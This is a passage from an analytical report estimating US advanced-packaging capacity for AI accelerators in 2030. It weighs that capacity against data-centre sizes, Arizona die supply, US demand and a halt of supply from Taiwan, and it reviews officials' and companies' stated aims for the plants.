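The two most powerful AI data centres running in late 2026 hold about 400,000 to 600,000 accelerators each. Epoch AI ranks SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis first in computing power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, which draws on SpaceX's stock market filing, estimates that the site held about 440,000 Nvidia Blackwells by June 2026. The site's estimated computing power has since risen by a third, so it probably now holds about 580,000.

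Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that all eight buildings at Oracle's site for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, were running by November, with about 50,000 Blackwell GPUs in each.

Larger deployments are planned. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projects that Microsoft's site in Mount Pleasant will have the computing power of 4.5 million H100s in 2028, about three times what Colossus 2 has now. Yicai's *英伟达：谷歌云计划将Vera Rubin基础设施扩展至96万块Rubin GPU* (2026) reports that Google Cloud plans to install up to 960,000 Nvidia Rubin GPUs across several sites. SpaceX's new target could require more than 2 million Rubins, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*.

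At ten packages per wafer, 25,000 wafers per month (wpm) would produce 250,000 packages a month, or 3 million a year, before losses. In the central case, US plants have the capacity to process 27,500 wpm for accelerators in December 2030, enough for about 229,000 packages of 5.5 reticles a month after losses. Today's packages are smaller, so the same lines could finish about 367,000 Blackwells or 275,000 Rubins a month.

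| Site or plan | Status | Accelerators | Months of US output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Oracle, Abilene | Running | 400,000 Blackwells | 1.1 |
| SpaceX, Colossus 2 | Running and growing | 580,000 Blackwells | 1.6 |
| Microsoft, Wisconsin | Full size in 2028 | 350,000 Blackwells and 410,000 Rubins | 2.5 |
| Google Cloud, several sites | Planned | 960,000 Rubins | 3.5 |
| SpaceX's new target | Planned | 2 million Rubins | 7.3 |

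The Wisconsin row assumes Blackwells in the first two buildings and Rubins in the other nine. It counts each Rubin as nearly nine H100s of computing power, the ratio implied by chip counts for another site in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. The figures in the last two rows would need to be halved if the companies are counting processor dies instead of packages.

Headline GPU counts can also exceed the number installed. In *Meta Prometheus*, Schilling describes Meta's Ohio cluster as having a million GPUs, but Epoch AI estimates that its current computing power is equivalent to only about 300,000 Blackwells.

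If we count only the plants that are federally supported in the narrow sense, each site would take about 1.7 times as long. Colossus 2 would still take less than three months.

The largest site in 2030 will be much bigger than any of today's, but its size is hard to predict. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued until the end of 2030, a single site would need about half of the world's annual accelerator output, so the trend will almost certainly slow.

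Planned power capacity is a better guide. Colossus 2 has about 1.2 gigawatts for its computing equipment, and the Wisconsin site should have almost 2.3 gigawatts in 2028. At the same rate of growth, a site would have about 6.5 gigawatts by the end of 2030. If each accelerator and its share of the server drew 4 to 5 kilowatts, that site would hold 1.3 to 1.6 million accelerators, equal to six to seven months of US output.

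Operators fill sites gradually, however. Oracle took about 17 months to fill Abilene, from the first racks in June 2025 to the last buildings in November 2026. At that pace, even the 6.5-gigawatt site would need only 33–41% of US output while it was being filled. US packaging capacity would therefore be enough for one leading AI company to build a very large cluster if other customers gave up some of their capacity.

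A single training run may need less than a whole site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that within two years the largest run could use the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100s. That is about 280,000 Rubins, or one month of US output.

Better chips also make a small share more valuable. If the 2.3 million accelerators that US plants package in 2030 were only as powerful as Rubin, they would equal about 20 million H100s. That is roughly the computing power of all AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

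### The dies made in Arizona

US plants will probably be able to package most, but not all, of the accelerator dies made in Arizona. Those dies could supply 4 million accelerators a year at the end of 2030, and the nearby Amkor and TSMC packaging plants could handle about 2 million of them. If Intel also filled its New Mexico lines with Arizona dies, the total would rise to 2.75 million, or about two-thirds.

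The rest would have to go to Asia for packaging. The share sent there depends on how many dies each accelerator uses. With four large dies per package instead of three, Arizona's dies would be enough for only 3.1 million accelerators, and US plants could package almost 90% of them. In the low case for US packaging, US plants could package only about one in eight.

Intel's part is the least certain because a customer would have to make its dies at TSMC in Arizona and then choose Intel's EMIB over the nearby CoWoS lines. Some of Intel's packaging in New Mexico will probably use dies from Taiwan or from Intel's own fabs.

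Phone chips compete for the same packaging plants. Apple's chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, said at the groundbreaking that Amkor would package the Apple chips TSMC makes "just down the road", according to 3D InCites (2025).

Scaling the unit count in Amkor's federal award up to 25,000 wafers per month gives 76 million units a year. Even if Amkor packaged only Apple's chips, that would fall short of the 100 million or more that Apple expects from Arizona in 2026. So packaging all of Arizona's accelerator dies in the US would probably mean sending more of its phone chips abroad.

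### Purchases by US data-centre operators

US plants will package only a small part of what US data centres buy. If the United States keeps its 72% share of the world's new AI computing power, it will buy about 29 million of the 40 million accelerators in the central demand projection for 2030. US output of 2.3 million would cover 8% of that, or roughly one month's purchases. The narrowly supported plants would cover 5% to 6%.

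US companies also use data centres abroad. Epoch AI's list includes a Microsoft site in Portugal and an OpenAI site in the United Arab Emirates. Counting purchases for such sites would reduce the 8% further.

The US plants could still matter a lot to one supplier. In the central projection, Nvidia and AMD together would sell about 14 million accelerators in 2030. US packaging capacity would cover about a sixth of those sales if the two companies took all of it.

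A supplier would value even a little extra capacity during a shortage. At an average price of $44,000, the US plants' output in 2030 would be worth about $100 billion. But the central projections put world packaging capacity slightly above demand that year, so much of this revenue might not depend on the US plants.

Covering a quarter of US purchases would require about 7 million accelerators a year. Even the high case reaches only 5 million during 2030 and an annual rate of 6.3 million in December.

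### A halt of supply from Taiwan

If Taiwan stopped supplying chips and packaging at the end of 2030, world accelerator output would probably fall by about 85%. Taiwan will have roughly 79% of packaging capacity for accelerators, assuming ASE and SPIL have 12,000 of the 20,000 wpm expected at contract packagers in Asia. About 90,000 wpm would remain elsewhere, and the US plants would have 30% of that.

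A shortage of dies would reduce output further. Arizona's fabs could supply about 4 million accelerators a year, and Chinese chipmakers perhaps another 2 million. Samsung and Intel could add some from their own fabs. The total would be 6 to 7 million, compared with world capacity of 43 million. Buyers outside China could get only about a tenth of normal world output.

The US plants would be useful in this situation mainly because some of their lines would already be running CoWoS. Plants in Malaysia and Korea would have capacity for about 4 million accelerators a year, enough to package all of Arizona's dies, but most of that capacity belongs to Intel, and customers couldn't quickly redesign a CoWoS package for EMIB. Amkor's Korean plants could take some of the work, but they are much smaller.

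If Korea and Japan kept shipping memory and substrates, the US plants could in principle continue at their full rate of 2.75 million accelerators a year. HBM might even be easier to get, because TSMC's Taiwanese plants would no longer be using it. Output could still fall, however. Arizona's fabs would need time to switch to the designs that customers had been making in Taiwan, and they might struggle without engineers and technical support from TSMC's headquarters. Amkor would also lose any modules it had been receiving from Taiwan for final assembly.

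A conflict that stopped shipping from Korea and Japan as well would halt US output once stocks ran out. Amkor's chief executive, Kevin Engel, said in March 2026 that the company can't build a part if the customer's memory doesn't arrive, MarketBeat reported. SK hynix's Indiana plant would not solve this, because it will stack DRAM made in Korea. Accelerators take about eight weeks to go from the packaging line to a customer, so US plants might have about 420,000 in progress, which they could finish only if they already had the substrates.

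Stockpiles could extend production, but no figures are available for how much memory US plants or their customers will hold in 2030. If HBM makes up 60% of component costs, it costs roughly $3,800 per accelerator, and a three-month supply for all the US plants would cost about $2.6 billion. The plants would also need substrates.

Existing data centres would keep running during a halt. If demand follows the central projection, US operators will install almost 90 million accelerators between 2027 and 2030, counted as 5.5-reticle packages. Full US output could replace about 3% of them each year. That might be enough to cover failures, but it would leave little for expansion. Operators could also use any accelerators that were in storage because there was no power for them yet.

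### What officials and companies say it is for

Officials have described the purpose of US packaging in ways that imply very different volumes. When the Commerce Department proposed Amkor's grant, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said a fundamental goal of the CHIPS Act was "full start to finish chip production" in the United States, according to NIST. Domestic packaging is necessary for that but not sufficient. If the standard includes memory and substrates, almost no accelerator will meet it in 2030, however many packaging lines the country has.

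Lael Brainard, then the White House's chief economic adviser, linked the final award to meeting AI demand "right here in America", NIST reported. If she meant all or most of that demand, 8% is far too little. NIST's summary of the award gives more modest aims: a reliable domestic packaging ecosystem and *helping* to meet demand for AI chips. Even the low case would help meet that demand to some extent.

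The companies mostly talk about giving customers a choice of location. TSMC (2024) said its work with Amkor would give customers "geographic flexibility" and shorten production times for chips from its Phoenix fabs. In Amkor's July 2026 announcement, Nvidia's head of operations, Debora Shoquist, described US packaging as part of making AI infrastructure resilient. Amkor also presented Arizona as an addition to its Asian plants, not a replacement.

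Engel has been the most specific about scale, promising a domestic "turnkey flow" for only a portion of production. He explained that countries increasingly want part of the AI supply chain in their own region because they see AI as a matter of national security. In its September announcement, Amkor promised customers a "full domestic turnkey manufacturing platform", but "full" seems to refer to the range of steps, from wafer bumping to final test, rather than the volume. Amkor could achieve this aim with a few thousand wafers a month.

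The argument that US capacity is too small to matter rests on its share of the total. BCG and SIA forecast a 3% US share of all chip packaging, and TSMC's Arizona fab met only 7% of US chip demand, according to a press report that TrendForce relayed in 2025. Both figures support the view that the US will remain dependent on Taiwan, though neither source describes the new packaging plants as pointless.

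Supporters and sceptics could therefore agree on the 6% and still disagree about whether it matters. A government agency or cloud company that needs some accelerators packaged in the United States could get 230,000, more than half the number now at Abilene, from a tenth of the plants' 2030 output. But even ten times the plants' full output would be less than a year's purchases, so it would not be enough for the whole US industry to keep growing without Taiwan.

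The supporters' case also depends on the accelerators reaching the buyers who need them most. In a shortage, the government would have to buy accelerators from customers that have prepaid for capacity, such as Nvidia, or find a legal way to have its own orders filled before theirs.
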